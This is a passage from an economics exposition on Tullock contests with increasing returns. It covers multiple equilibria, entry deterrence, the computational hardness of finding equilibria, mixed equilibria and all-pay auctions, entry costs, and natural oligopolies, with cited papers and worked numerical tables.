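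S ≤ q^(α−1) − q^α

The right side is largest at q = 1 − 1/α, where it equals

(α − 1)^(α−1) / α^α

This number is the entry threshold. If the rivals' total score is above it, every positive investment loses money. If the total equals the threshold, the best investment only breaks even. The threshold is 0.715 when α = 1.1, 0.385 when α = 1.5 and 0.25 when α = 2.

A group of m active participants must pass two tests to be in equilibrium. No member may prefer to leave, which requires m to be at most α/(α − 1), the cap from the previous section. No outsider may profit by entering, so the members' scores must add up to at least the entry threshold. Each member has a share of 1/m, and the condition for the best investment then gives each one's spending as

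αV(m − 1)/m²

The table applies these formulas to α = 1.1, where the total score must be at least 0.715.

| Active participants | Total score | Each one's spending | Each one's profit | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (fails) | 0.705 | 20.6% | 4.4% | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.740 | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.760 | 15.3% | 1.4% | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.772 | 13.5% | 0.8% | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.779 | 12.0% | 0.5% | 0.125 |
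| 9 | 0.783 | 10.9% | 0.2% | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.786 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.100 |
| 11 | 0.787 | 9.1% | 0% | 0.091 |

In equilibrium, any number of participants from five to eleven can be active. Four is just too few, because a fifth could invest about 10% of the prize and make a profit of 0.13% of the prize.

Cornes and Hartley prove the general result for identical participants and exponents above 1 and up to 2. If there are fewer potential participants than a certain lower limit, they all invest and the equilibrium is unique. Otherwise, there is an equilibrium with m active participants for every whole number m from that limit up to α/(α − 1) or the number of potential participants, whichever is smaller. When α = 1.1, a contest open to five or fewer has one equilibrium. If it is open to six, either all six invest or any five of them do.

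The next table gives the range for several exponents when there are plenty of potential participants.

| Exponent α | Fewest active | Most active | HHI with the fewest | HHI with the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 33 | 101 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 1.05 | 8 | 21 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| 1.1 | 5 | 11 | 0.200 | 0.091 |
| 1.25 | 3 | 5 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

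For exponents just above one, the smallest number of active participants possible in equilibrium is about a third of the largest. The exponent and the costs therefore do not always determine how concentrated a contest is or how much its participants earn. At α = 1.1, a contest with five active participants is highly concentrated by the standard of the US merger guidelines, but the same contest with six is not. At α = 1.5, each active participant makes a profit of 12.5% of the prize if two are active, and no profit if three are.

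A fixed entry fee lowers both ends of the range. If entering costs 0.2% of the prize at α = 1.1, four participants can be an equilibrium, because a fifth would earn only 0.13% before paying the fee. Ten participants would each earn only 0.1% before the fee, so ten cannot be an equilibrium, and the range becomes four to nine.

### Which participants are active

Even if we knew how many participants were active, we would not know which ones. When twenty identical participants could enter a contest with α = 1.1, any group of five to eleven of them can be the active participants in an equilibrium, which makes 778,430 pure equilibria. With α = 1, the same twenty participants have only one, in which they all invest.

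Cornes and Hartley show, however, that each possible group of active participants has exactly one equilibrium, even if their costs differ. The same argument proves uniqueness in proportional contests. Increasing returns add the choice between taking part and staying out, so equilibria can differ only in who is active.

Cornes and Hartley distinguish two degrees of uncertainty. With three identical participants and α = 2, any two can be active, but the total score is the same in every case, so an observer can predict it without knowing who will invest. With three identical participants and α = 1.5, either all three or any two can be active, and the total score depends on how many are, so an observer cannot predict even the total without knowing how the participants will coordinate.

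Differences in cost narrow the set of equilibria but can still leave more than one. Suppose that α = 1.5, Ann's unit cost is 0.9, and Bob and Carol each have a unit cost of 1. The three cannot all be active, because each would need at least a third of the prize to avoid a loss, and Ann would take more than a third. But any two can be active. If Ann and Bob are, Ann gets 54% of the prize and makes a profit of 16.7% of its value, while Bob gets 46% and makes 8.8%. If Bob and Carol are active, they make 12.5% each and Ann makes nothing. With α = 1 and the same costs, all three would invest, with shares of 38%, 31% and 31%.

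If Ann's and Bob's costs were both 0.8, only one equilibrium would remain, with Ann and Bob active and Carol staying out. Carol and one of the others could no longer keep out the third.

### How inefficient incumbents keep out a cheaper rival

An outsider with a lower cost can profit against a higher total score. If the outsider's unit cost is c and the incumbents' is 1, the entry threshold is divided by c^α. When α = 1.1, an outsider therefore needs a cost advantage of more than 3.0% to profit from entering against five incumbents, more than 6.7% against seven, and more than 8.3% against eleven. When α = 1.5, it needs more than 11% against two incumbents and more than 24% against three.

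At α = 2, with two incumbents, the figure is 29%, as in the earlier example from Arnosti and Weinberg. The lowest-cost participant in that example is never active, because only participants with equal costs can share the prize and no other participant has costs as low. If it did invest, it would take more than half the prize. Any other participant would then get less than the half it needs to break even and would leave, and a participant investing alone is never in equilibrium.

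Cornes and Hartley conclude more broadly that when α/(α − 1) is a whole number, that number of participants of any one type, even the least efficient, can be the only active ones in equilibrium. But their conditions for equilibrium also require that outsiders cannot profit by entering. A group of inefficient participants can therefore keep out more efficient rivals only if the rivals' cost advantage is no larger than the limit just calculated, which is 8.3% at α = 1.1 and 29% at α = 2.

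These results depend on the outsider expecting the incumbents to keep their investments unchanged. Suppose five incumbents each spend 17.6% of the prize at α = 1.1, and an identical outsider considers entering. If it spent the same, it would get 16.7% of the prize and lose 0.9%. But if the incumbents responded by cutting their spending to 15.3%, and the outsider also spent 15.3%, all six would make a profit. Whether incumbents can keep others out depends on whether they have committed to their investments, for example by building plants with no other use, or could still scale back.

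### What could select an equilibrium

If one participant invests first and the others see that investment before choosing their own, the first mover can sometimes exclude everyone else by raising its score to the entry threshold or just above it. With V = 1 and a unit cost of 1, the necessary investment is the threshold raised to the power 1/α.

| Exponent α | Investment that excludes everyone else | First mover's profit |
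|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of the prize | 0% |
| 1.1 | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| 1.5 | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |

These investments deter any number of identical followers, since no follower could make a profit even as the only entrant. At α = 1.1, the first mover makes a profit of 26.3% of the prize, compared with 22.5% if it and a single rival invested at the same time. At α = 2, it makes half the prize, whereas it would break even if both invested at the same time. In a proportional contest, the first mover would have to invest the entire value of the prize to keep followers out.

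The first mover ends up as the only participant. This cannot happen in a pure equilibrium when everyone chooses at once, because a lone participant would want to cut its investment. A first mover cannot cut its investment after the others stay out, so its advantage depends on the investment being both visible and irreversible. Perez-Castrillo and Verdier also find that a leader's ability to pre-empt rivals depends on how investment translates into the chance of winning.

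Moving first has milder effects in other contests. According to *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), Linster predicted in 1993 that two identical participants would invest the same amounts whether they moved together or in turn, but that this would not hold for three. *Optimal sequential contests* (2024) finds that early movers invest more to discourage later ones, but later movers cut back by less than the early movers add, so total investment rises. In *Stackelberg Competition with Endogenous Entry*, Etro finds that when followers can enter freely, a leader in a contest invests more than each of them. With increasing returns, early movers can exclude later ones completely, because followers who cannot profitably invest a substantial amount invest nothing.

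**History.** Participants might instead reach an equilibrium by adjusting to one another over time. Suppose that α = 2, Ann, Bob and Carol all have a unit cost of 1, and they take turns choosing their best response to the others' current investments. Ann starts with 0.1, Bob responds with 0.245 and Carol with 0.413. If Ann moves next, she raises her investment to about 0.5, and Bob then does best to leave. If Bob moves next, he raises his to 0.49, and Ann does best to leave. In both cases the two who remain end up investing 0.5 each, and only the order of turns determines whether Ann or Bob remains with Carol.

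An entrant willing to accept a temporary loss can also change the outcome. In the earlier example of five identical incumbents at α = 1.1, each spending 17.6% of the prize, suppose a sixth participant enters and spends 15.3%. The first incumbent to reconsider now faces rivals with a total score of 0.718, just above the entry threshold, and does best to leave, so the entrant replaces it and five participants remain. If the entrant had spent only 14%, the first incumbent to respond would have stayed and cut its spending to about 10%, and further turns would have brought all six participants to 15.3%.

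At α = 1.1, equilibria with more active participants are less resistant to small changes in investment. The equilibrium with eleven is the most fragile because all eleven only break even, so if the others invest even slightly more, a participant does best to leave. With ten active, the other nine would have to raise their investments by about 1% to drive one out. The required increase is about 7% with seven active and about 19% with five.

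However, smaller groups are easier to enter. With five active participants, a 3% cut in everyone's investment would make room for a sixth, while with seven it would take a cut of about 7% to make room for an eighth. By this measure, a group of seven is the best protected against both exit and entry. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that all participants change their investments together, and disturbances in a real contest may be much larger.

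After a very small disturbance, taking turns does restore any equilibrium with five to ten active participants. When the rivals' total score rises slightly, an active participant's best response is to lower its own score by only part of that rise, about half with five active and about four fifths with ten. Ghosh proved that if one number in a list is repeatedly replaced with minus a fraction of the sum of the others, they all shrink to zero, provided the fractions stay below one by some margin and every number keeps being replaced. Here the numbers are the differences between the participants' scores and their equilibrium scores. Ghosh used this result to prove the convergence described earlier for contests without increasing returns. With increasing returns, it applies only near each equilibrium, so it explains why a contest would stay at an equilibrium but not how it got there.

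**Agreements and threats.** When the same participants compete repeatedly, they can make the choice of equilibrium depend on past behaviour. Chowdhury and Sheremeta point out in *Multiple Equilibria in Tullock Contests* that this can support a wide range of payoffs. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are identical, α = 1.5 and the contest takes place twice. In the first round, Ann and Bob each spend 33.3% of the prize, just enough to keep Carol out, instead of the usual 37.5%. If both do this, they are also the active pair in the second round, where each makes a profit of 12.5% of the prize. If one of them deviates, Carol replaces that participant in the second round.

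Either incumbent could gain at most about 0.2% of the prize by deviating in the first round, but would then lose 12.5% of it in the second. The threat is credible because the second round is in equilibrium whichever pair is active. No such arrangement can work in a two-round proportional contest, because the last round has only one equilibrium and so can't be used to reward or punish first-round behavior. Increasing returns can therefore make it easier for incumbents to limit their spending, as long as they agree on who would replace an incumbent that deviates.

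### Several equilibria do not prove increasing returns

Chowdhury and Sheremeta also show that an exponent of one does not guarantee a unique equilibrium when the payoffs are more complicated. In one of their examples, two identical participants compete for a prize of 1 under the proportional rule, but the winner pays 0.25 per unit of investment and the loser pays 1.75. In one equilibrium, both invest 0.4. In two others, one participant invests about 0.53 and the other about 0.14. The participant who invests more is likely to win and pay the low rate, while the other invests little because they are likely to lose and pay the high rate.

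There can also be several equilibria when the loser benefits from the winner's investment, as in a research race without effective patents. One participant then invests heavily and the other mostly waits to copy the results. A tax on the winner's profits can also produce several equilibria, as can risk aversion. *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (Cornes and Hartley, 2008) gives an example of identical risk-averse participants with both equal and unequal equilibria.

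Chowdhury and Sheremeta's examples need large departures from the basic model, though. The loser's unit cost has to be more than five times the winner's, or the tax rate above 80%. With increasing returns, an exponent α of 1.01 is enough for multiple equilibria if more than 33 identical participants could enter. Still, if one industry has settled at two large firms and a similar one at three, that alone does not show that α is above one.

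Multiplicity also makes a policy's effects harder to predict. Chowdhury and Sheremeta note that equilibria can respond differently to the same change, so any prediction has to specify the starting equilibrium. At α = 1.1, for instance, a subsidy that lowers an outsider's costs by 5% would bring that outsider into the contest if five identical incumbents were active, but would have no effect if seven were.

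### Finding an equilibrium can be computationally hard

In a proportional contest, a computer can find the equilibrium by adjusting the total investment until the shares add up to one. When some participants have exponents above one, it must also work out which of them are active. With 20 such participants there are about a million possible active groups, and with 50 there are more than a quadrillion.

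He and colleagues prove that deciding whether a contest has any pure equilibrium is NP-complete when many participants have exponents above 1 and up to 2. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and logistics, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

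The proof turns the subset-sum problem into a contest. The problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, the list might be 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the target 12. He and colleagues assign one participant to each number and choose the exponents so that the minimum shares are 3/12, 4/12, 5/12 and 6/12. They choose the participants' efficiencies so that all four have the same highest total score at which they are willing to invest. An extra participant, with an exponent of 4, stays out only if the others' total score is at least that high.

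The total score must therefore equal that level, where each active participant has exactly its minimum share. Since shares must add up to one, the contest has an equilibrium only if some of the numbers add up to 12. Here 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, so the equilibrium has three active participants with shares of 25%, 33% and 42%. If the target were 16, no combination of the numbers would add up to it, and the contest would have no pure equilibrium. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore solve the puzzle for lists of any length.

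The result implies that, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, there are contests in which participants who take turns adjusting their investments would not reach an exact equilibrium in any reasonable time, even though one exists. If they always reached one quickly when it existed, a computer could simulate the process and solve the puzzle quickly too.

Equilibria are much easier to find in many contests. With identical participants and an exponent of at most 2, the formulas above give every pure equilibrium. He and colleagues provide a fast method for contests in which only a few participants have exponents between 1 and 2, because a computer can then try every combination of those few. Their hardness proof relies on giving participants different exponents, so it does not show that contests with a common exponent and different costs are equally hard.

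Finding an exact equilibrium is also difficult. When one exists and the exponents above 1 are not too close to 1, He and colleagues can find an approximate equilibrium fairly quickly. In an approximate equilibrium, nobody could gain more than a small fraction of the prize by changing their investment. Halving that fraction roughly quadruples the time the method needs. In one of their simulated contests with ten participants, two approximate equilibria had almost the same total score, but the active pair was participants 1 and 8 in one and participants 4 and 7 in the other.

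Accepting approximate equilibria makes the computation easier but the prediction less precise. If identical participants at α = 1.1 ignore any gain smaller than 0.25% of the prize, the number of active participants can be anything from 4 to 50, instead of 5 to 11. This tolerance is large relative to a small participant's revenue. With 50 active, each would receive 2% of the prize and spend nearly 2.2%, losing about 8% of its revenue, which a business would be unlikely to ignore for long. But where participants cannot measure their profits accurately, or are slow to leave, more may be active than the cap allows.

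## What happens when no pure equilibrium exists?

Some contests have no pure equilibrium because, whatever amounts the participants invest, at least one would do better to change. As explained above, this happens whenever all participants share an exponent above 2. It can also happen at lower exponents if one participant is much stronger than the rest. These contests still have equilibria, but at least one participant must choose its investment at random.

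### When one participant is too strong

Cornes and Hartley multiply each participant's score by a weight, so a participant with a weight of 2 gets twice the score of one with a weight of 1 from the same investment. With two participants and an exponent α between 1 and 2, no pure equilibrium exists if one weight is more than 1/(α − 1) times the other. For α = 1.5, this means one weight is more than twice the other.

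A difference in unit costs has the same effect. Let Ann pay c per unit, with c below 1, and let Bob pay 1. If both made their best investments, each would spend αV times the product of the two shares, so they would spend the same amount. Ann would get 1/c times as many units for her money, which would leave Bob with a share of c^α/(1 + c^α). That is below the minimum share of 1 − 1/α when

c^α < α − 1

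which is how Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes*, state the condition. The table shows how large an advantage a two-person contest can have before its pure equilibrium disappears.

| Exponent α | Largest ratio of weights | Largest cost advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 88% |
| 1.25 | 4 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 37% |
| 1.75 | 1.33 | 15% |
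| 2 | 1 | 0% |

At exponents close to one, only an enormous advantage rules out a pure equilibrium. Adding competitors does not necessarily restore it. If α = 1.5 and Ann's unit cost is 0.5, no pure equilibrium exists however many rivals with a unit cost of 1 she faces, because they can neither keep her out nor break even when she competes.

The rules for combining several contests can also remove the pure equilibrium, even if each contest is proportional. Kuang and Lu consider two identical rivals, such as political parties, who compete in several districts for a prize that goes to whoever wins the majority. With six districts and an exponent of one in each, both rivals spend 15/32 of the prize, or 47%, and expect to win half. With seven, the same calculation gives spending of 35/64 each, or 55%, which is more than they expect to win, so both would rather withdraw. In an ordinary two-person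 contest with exponent α, each rival spends α/4 of the prize, so a majority contest over seven districts gives evenly matched rivals the same incentives as a single contest with an exponent of about 2.2.

### Outbidding and dropping out

Suppose that α = 3, V = 1 and two participants each have a unit cost of 1. Under the usual condition for the best investment, each would spend 75% of the prize, or 150% in total. Baye and colleagues point out that this figure led to a long discussion of "over-dissipation", in which rivals supposedly spend more than the prize is worth. But each would win half the prize, for a net loss of 25% of its value, so either would do better to invest nothing. The other could then win with a tiny investment, which would give the first a reason to invest again.

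If Ann and Bob take turns responding to each other, their investments cycle. Ann starts with 0.05 and Bob responds with 0.136. Ann raises her investment to 0.279, Bob raises his to 0.455, and Ann raises hers to 0.615. Any positive investment would now lose Bob money, so he drops out. Ann can then cut her investment almost to nothing, and if she cuts it to 0.05, the cycle starts again.

A participant whose investment is predictable can be exploited. If Bob knows that Ann will invest little, he can outbid her cheaply, and if he knows that she will invest a lot, he can save his money. In a mixed equilibrium, Ann and Bob each choose how much to invest at random from a calculated distribution, so neither can exploit the other in this way.

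### The all-pay auction

Mixed equilibria are easiest to calculate in the all-pay auction, the limiting case in which the highest investment, or bid, always wins. Two identical bidders have no pure equilibrium there, because each could beat any bid below V by bidding slightly more.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) prove in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that in the only equilibrium, both bidders choose at random between 0 and V, with every amount equally likely. A bid of b then beats the rival with probability b/V, so it earns b on average, which equals its cost. All bids from 0 to V therefore break even, and higher bids lose money, so neither bidder can gain by changing strategy. The average bid is V/2, so expected total spending equals the prize.

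Total spending can be anything from zero to twice the prize, and it exceeds the prize half the time. The winner's bid averages two thirds of the prize and the loser's averages one third, so the winner typically gains about as much as the loser loses.

A mixed equilibrium can describe a real contest even if no one deliberately randomizes, as long as rivals cannot predict each other's bids. But every bid in the equilibrium range has the same expected payoff, so a bidder has no incentive to choose bids with the frequencies the equilibrium requires. This makes a mixed equilibrium a less reliable prediction than a pure one in which any deviation would lower the bidder's payoff.

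If Ann's unit cost is c and Bob's is 1, Ann still chooses uniformly between 0 and 1 unit when V = 1. Bob stays out with probability 1 − c and otherwise chooses uniformly from the same range. Ann's expected profit is 1 − c, and Bob's is zero. If Ann's costs are 20% lower than Bob's (c = 0.8), she wins 60% of the time and her expected profit is 20% of the prize. In a proportional contest with the same costs, Ann would get 56% of the prize, and profits would be 31% of the prize for Ann and 20% for Bob. The higher exponent hardly changes their expected shares, but it eliminates Bob's profit and reduces Ann's.

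### Exponents between 2 and infinity

For finite exponents above 2, Baye and colleagues showed in a 1994 paper that two identical participants have a symmetric mixed equilibrium. They first allowed only whole-dollar investments, which makes the number of choices finite, so a theorem by Nash guarantees an equilibrium. For a prize of $3 at α = 3, each participant invests $0 with probability 1/7, $1 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 3/7. Each expects a profit of about 21 cents, and together they spend $2.57 on average, or 86% of the prize.

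Smaller steps raise this percentage. If the prize is worth 80 steps, the pair spend at least 97.5% of its value on average. If they can invest any amount, they spend 100% on average. They never average more than 100%, because either could avoid an expected loss by investing nothing.

Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, extended the comparison with the all-pay auction to participants who value the prize differently. For every exponent α of 2 or more, there is an equilibrium with the same expected profits, average spending and chances of winning as in the all-pay auction. If Ann has a 20% cost advantage, in this equilibrium she expects 60% of the prize and a profit worth 20% of it, whether α is 2, 10 or 100.

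Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, proved that in a symmetric equilibrium, participants choose their investments from an infinite list of separate amounts that approach zero. The table gives the three largest, with the probability of each in brackets. The last column follows from Ewerhart's numerical estimates.

| Exponent α | Largest investment | Second largest | Third largest | Chance that the pair spend more than the prize |
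|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 56% of the prize (89%) | 7% (9%) | 1% (2%) | 79% |
| 3 | 60% (79%) | 14% (14%) | 5% (4%) | 63% |
| 4 | 67% (65%) | 27% (19%) | 13% (8%) | 42% |
| 10 | 84% (31%) | 62% (16%) | 48% (12%) | 47% |

The amounts are separate because, at any finite exponent, expected profit is such a smooth function of investment that if it were flat over some interval, it would be flat everywhere. It can't be flat everywhere, because investing more than the prize is worth always loses money. At α = 3, investing 35% of the prize loses about 2% of the prize on average. Ewerhart calls this the cost of being "halfhearted". The amount is too small to compete with a rival who invests 60%, and more than is needed against one who invests 14% or less.

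The list is infinite because it cannot have a smallest positive amount. If it did, a participant investing that amount would get at most half the prize, since the rival would always invest at least as much. Increasing the investment by 1% would then raise the participant's share by at least α/2 per cent. At the best investment, the extra reward must equal the extra cost, so the participant would spend at least α/2 times the expected reward, which is a loss when α is above 2.

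### Two participants have only one equilibrium

Ewerhart (2024) proves in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* that the two-person contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies. The multiple pure equilibria at exponents up to 2 arise only when more than two participants could enter. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that if a two-person contest has a pure equilibrium in which any deviation would leave the deviating player worse off, it has no other equilibrium, pure or mixed.

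Part of the explanation is that a two-person contest is equivalent to a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Kuang and Lu add the rival's spending to each participant's payoff. Neither can control what the rival spends, so their best choices stay the same, but the two payoffs now always add to V. In any two-person game with a constant total, all equilibria give the same payoffs. Kuang and Lu use this to show that expected spending, shares and profits are the same in every equilibrium, at every exponent. Proving that the probabilities are also unique takes much more work.

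For contests between two unequal participants, Feng and Lu (2017) prove that equilibrium is unique at intermediate exponents in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in two-player asymmetric Tullock contests with intermediate discriminatory power*, and Ewerhart (2017) proves uniqueness for all exponents up to 2 in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*. Ewerhart also shows that an organiser who wants to maximise spending and can handicap the stronger participant always prefers a higher exponent.

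When an unequal pair has no pure equilibrium at an exponent of 2 or less, only the weaker participant randomises. For example, if α = 1.5 and Ann and Bob have unit costs of 0.5 and 1, Ann spends 26.5% of the prize on 0.529 units. A first mover would buy the same amount to exclude Bob, because he can at best break even against it. Bob invests a third of the prize 79% of the time and nothing otherwise, which is often enough to deter Ann from cutting back. Ann expects to win 74% of the prize and make a profit equal to 47% of it, while Bob expects no profit. If Ann's unit cost fell to 0.4, she would still buy 0.529 units, but Bob would take part only 63% of the time.

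### Equal on average, lopsided in each contest

When α = 3, two identical participants each receive half the prize on average, but they divide it equally in only about 65% of contests. In about a third of contests, one invests 60% of the prize, the other invests 14% or less, and the larger investor receives over 98% of the prize. The HHI of their shares therefore averages 0.67 across contests, although the HHI of their expected shares is 0.5.

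This average follows from the earlier formula for total profit. In a mixed equilibrium, every positive investment that a participant might choose satisfies, on average, the condition for a best investment. The formula and its lower limit on the HHI, 1 − 1/α, therefore also hold on average. Identical pairs make no expected profit at exponents of 2 and above, so their average HHI equals this limit. It rises from 0.5 at α = 2 to 0.9 at α = 10 and approaches 1 as the contest approaches an all-pay auction, although each participant's expected share is always half.

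How much this matters depends on how long an investment lasts. If two firms compete for a new contract every month and choose their spending again each time, their shares will even out over the years. If they build plants that last for decades, a single random choice could leave one of them dominant for decades. With data on repeated contests, researchers would have to calculate the HHI for each contest before averaging, because the firms' average shares would hide the concentration.

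### With more than two participants, some may stay out

An all-pay auction with three identical bidders has infinitely many equilibria, which Baye and colleagues describe in full in their 1996 paper. At one extreme, all three draw their bids from the same distribution and each wins a third of the time. At the other, two bid as they would without the third, who never bids. In one equilibrium between these extremes, the third bids nothing half the time and otherwise bids at least a quarter of the prize. Overall, it wins 29% of the time and each of the others wins 35%. In all of these equilibria, each bidder's expected profit is zero and expected total spending equals the prize, so the number of active bidders can't be inferred from either figure.

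But if the three bidders' costs differ even slightly, only the two with the lowest costs bid. With unit costs of 1, 1.01 and 1.02, the third bidder gets nothing, whereas it would get 33% of the prize in a proportional contest.

When one strong bidder faces several equally weak ones, total spending depends on which equilibrium they play. Baye and colleagues give the example of a consumer group lobbying against firms that each want a monopoly. If preventing the monopoly is worth 25% more to the consumers than winning it is to a firm, the consumers and a single active firm together spend 90% of the monopoly's value on average. If two firms lobby equally hard, total spending falls to 88%. An official who collected the money as bribes would therefore prefer that only one firm lobby.

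At finite exponents above 2, there is an equilibrium in which only two of several identical participants are active, and they can be any two. A third would lose money by investing, because any investment that at best breaks even against one rival does worse against two. Ewerhart's 2015 paper extends this equilibrium to participants who value the prize differently. The two who value it most are active, and the rest stay out. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2017) gives conditions under which every equilibrium, not only this one, has the same expected profits and spending as the corresponding all-pay auction.

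Randomising can also allow more participants to be active than the cap of α/(α − 1). Ewerhart notes that n identical participants have a symmetric mixed equilibrium whenever n exceeds this cap, or equivalently whenever α is above n/(n − 1). At α = 1.1, a contest open to a thousand identical participants therefore has an equilibrium in which all of them randomise, as well as the pure equilibria with five to eleven active. In the mixed equilibrium, each participant expects 0.1% of the prize and no profit. But because expected profits are zero, the average HHI in any one contest is 0.091, the same as if eleven participants had shared the prize equally.

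## Does a larger prize bring more participants or more profit?

If the exponent α is above one and stays the same at every scale, a larger prize brings larger investments and larger profits, but not more participants. At α = 1.1, between five and eleven identical participants can be active in a pure equilibrium, whether the prize is a million dollars or a billion.

Shares depend only on the ratios between investments. If the prize becomes ten times as large and everyone invests ten times as much, the shares stay the same, and every reward, cost and profit is ten times as large. Any change of investment that would have lost money in the smaller contest also loses money in the larger one, so each equilibrium of the smaller contest has a counterpart there.

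With five active participants and a prize of $1 million, each spends $176,000 and keeps $24,000. If the prize is $100 million, each spends $17.6 million and keeps $2.4 million. The larger profit does not attract a sixth participant, because the five incumbents are also investing a hundred times as much.

The same scaling holds in a proportional contest, where a larger prize does not by itself change who is active. The two kinds of contest respond differently to a larger prize only when entry has a fixed cost.

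### Fixed entry costs

Suppose that each participant must pay a fixed fee F to enter, such as the price of a licence or the cost of preparing a bid. In a proportional contest, n identical participants each make a profit of V/n² before the fee. Participants enter until one more would push this profit below F, so about √(V/F) enter. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) analyses this as a game in which participants decide in turn whether to pay the fee, and those who have paid then compete.

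| Prize divided by entry fee | Entrants when α = 1 | Most participants who can cover the fee when α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

In the proportional contest, the prize must quadruple for the number of entrants to double, because each new entrant reduces both the others' shares and their profit margins. At α = 1.1, the fee limits entry while the prize is small. Once the prize is 1,000 times the fee, ten participants can each cover the fee. A larger prize does not attract an eleventh, because eleven participants would only break even before paying the fee.

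When the prize grows, participants in both contests spend most of the increase on larger investments. The rest covers the fees of additional entrants in the proportional contest, but becomes profit for the existing participants at α = 1.1. When the prize is a million times the fee, the proportional contest has a thousand participants who each earn just enough to cover the fee, while the contest with α = 1.1 has ten who each earn a thousand times the fee.

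Entry costs also make it harder to judge profit from the number of participants. If the fee is just under a quarter of the prize, only two participants enter a proportional contest. They spend half the prize on competing and almost all of the other half on fees. Cornes and Hartley calculate that four entrants together spend 75% of the prize on competing, and at least 91% when fees are included.

### Natural oligopolies

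Economists had already found markets that have room for only a few firms, however large the market grows. Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, study firms that sell products of different quality to consumers who each buy at most one unit. They consider the case where better products cost so little more to make that all consumers would choose the best one if every product sold at cost. They prove that only a limited number of firms can then sell anything above cost. Once the market has that many firms, neither more customers nor lower fixed costs will add another. They call this a natural oligopoly.

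The limit comes from price competition and does not depend on the number of consumers. In their model, richer consumers will pay more for quality, so the best product goes to the highest earners, the second best to the next group, and so on. If production costs nothing per unit, their equations imply that the highest income among a firm's customers must be more than twice the lowest. Otherwise, the firm would gain by cutting its price and taking customers from the next firm down. So if incomes range from $30,000 to $100,000, at most two firms can sell anything. The better one serves people down to an income somewhere below $50,000, and the other serves everyone else who buys. A third would need customers with incomes below $25,000, and there are none.

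The limit disappears if consumers disagree about which product is best when all sell at cost. For example, if quality is expensive to produce, poorer consumers may prefer a cheaper product. New firms can then fit between existing ones, and the number of firms can grow without limit as the market grows or fixed costs fall.

Sutton later developed a broader theory based on sunk costs, which firms cannot recover if they leave the market. The theory divides these costs into two kinds, as Ellickson (2000) explains in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*. Exogenous sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory, do not depend on how firms compete. A larger market has room for more firms because it can cover more of these costs. The entry fee F is like an exogenous sunk cost, and √(V/F) is also the number of firms in a Cournot market where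 customers always spend V in total and each firm pays F to enter.

Endogenous sunk costs, such as advertising and research, are those that firms choose to incur to make customers willing to pay more. As a market grows, winning customers becomes more valuable, so firms spend more on advertising and research, and the extra spending can use up revenue that would otherwise support new firms.

Sutton's non-fragmentation theorem, as Ellickson states it, gives a condition under which this must happen. Let S be the size of the market, measured by total sales. Suppose a firm that spends K times as much as any rival on fixed costs always earns at least δS before subtracting those costs, where δ is a positive number that does not depend on S. Then the largest firm's market share has a minimum that does not depend on S.

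To see why, let S be total sales and s the largest firm's share of them. No firm can spend more than its own sales without making a loss, so no firm's fixed costs exceed sS. A newcomer that spent K times as much as the highest-spending firm would therefore spend at most KsS, and would earn at least δS. Entering this way is unprofitable only if s is at least δ/K. For example, if a newcomer that triples the highest spending always earns 30% of total sales, the largest firm must have a share of at least 10%.

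A contest with a finite exponent does not satisfy this condition, because a participant who spends a hundred times as much as each rival still wins only a small part of the prize if there are enough rivals. Heavy spending can still pay, however. Suppose that a thousand participants each spend 0.1% of the prize. At α = 1.1, a newcomer who spends 10% of the prize wins 13.7% of it and makes a profit of 3.7%. In a proportional contest, the same newcomer would win only 9.1% and lose money. Increasing returns therefore prevent small shares for a similar reason, which is that someone can profit by spending much more than the others.

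Ellickson also shows that Sutton's model of quality is equivalent to a model in which firms spend to reduce their unit costs, provided customers care only about the price per unit of quality. Doubling quality at the same price is then like halving the price. This brings the theory closer to a contest with economies of scale, although firms in Sutton's model also choose their prices.

### Do larger markets have more firms?

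Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) compares twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Where firms advertised little, the lowest levels of concentration fell towards zero as markets grew, but where they advertised heavily, concentration stayed well above zero even in the largest markets. Sutton's theory predicts only a minimum level of concentration, because the actual level also depends on factors such as who entered first and how fiercely firms compete on price. The HHI of 1 − 1/α in a contest is likewise only a minimum.

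Ellickson points out two difficulties with tests on manufacturing. Many manufacturers sell nationwide, so each country provides only one observation per industry. Researchers can compare different industries instead, but they then need estimates of the cost of an efficient factory, which are often poor. Tests on shops avoid both problems because each city is a separate market for the same industry.

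Ellickson compared American supermarkets with small grocery stores. Supermarkets compete by offering larger stores and more products, while small groceries compete mainly on location. As cities grow, the lowest combined market share of the four largest firms levels off above 30% for supermarkets but falls below 10% for small groceries. The limit for supermarkets was about the same in 1972 and 1998.

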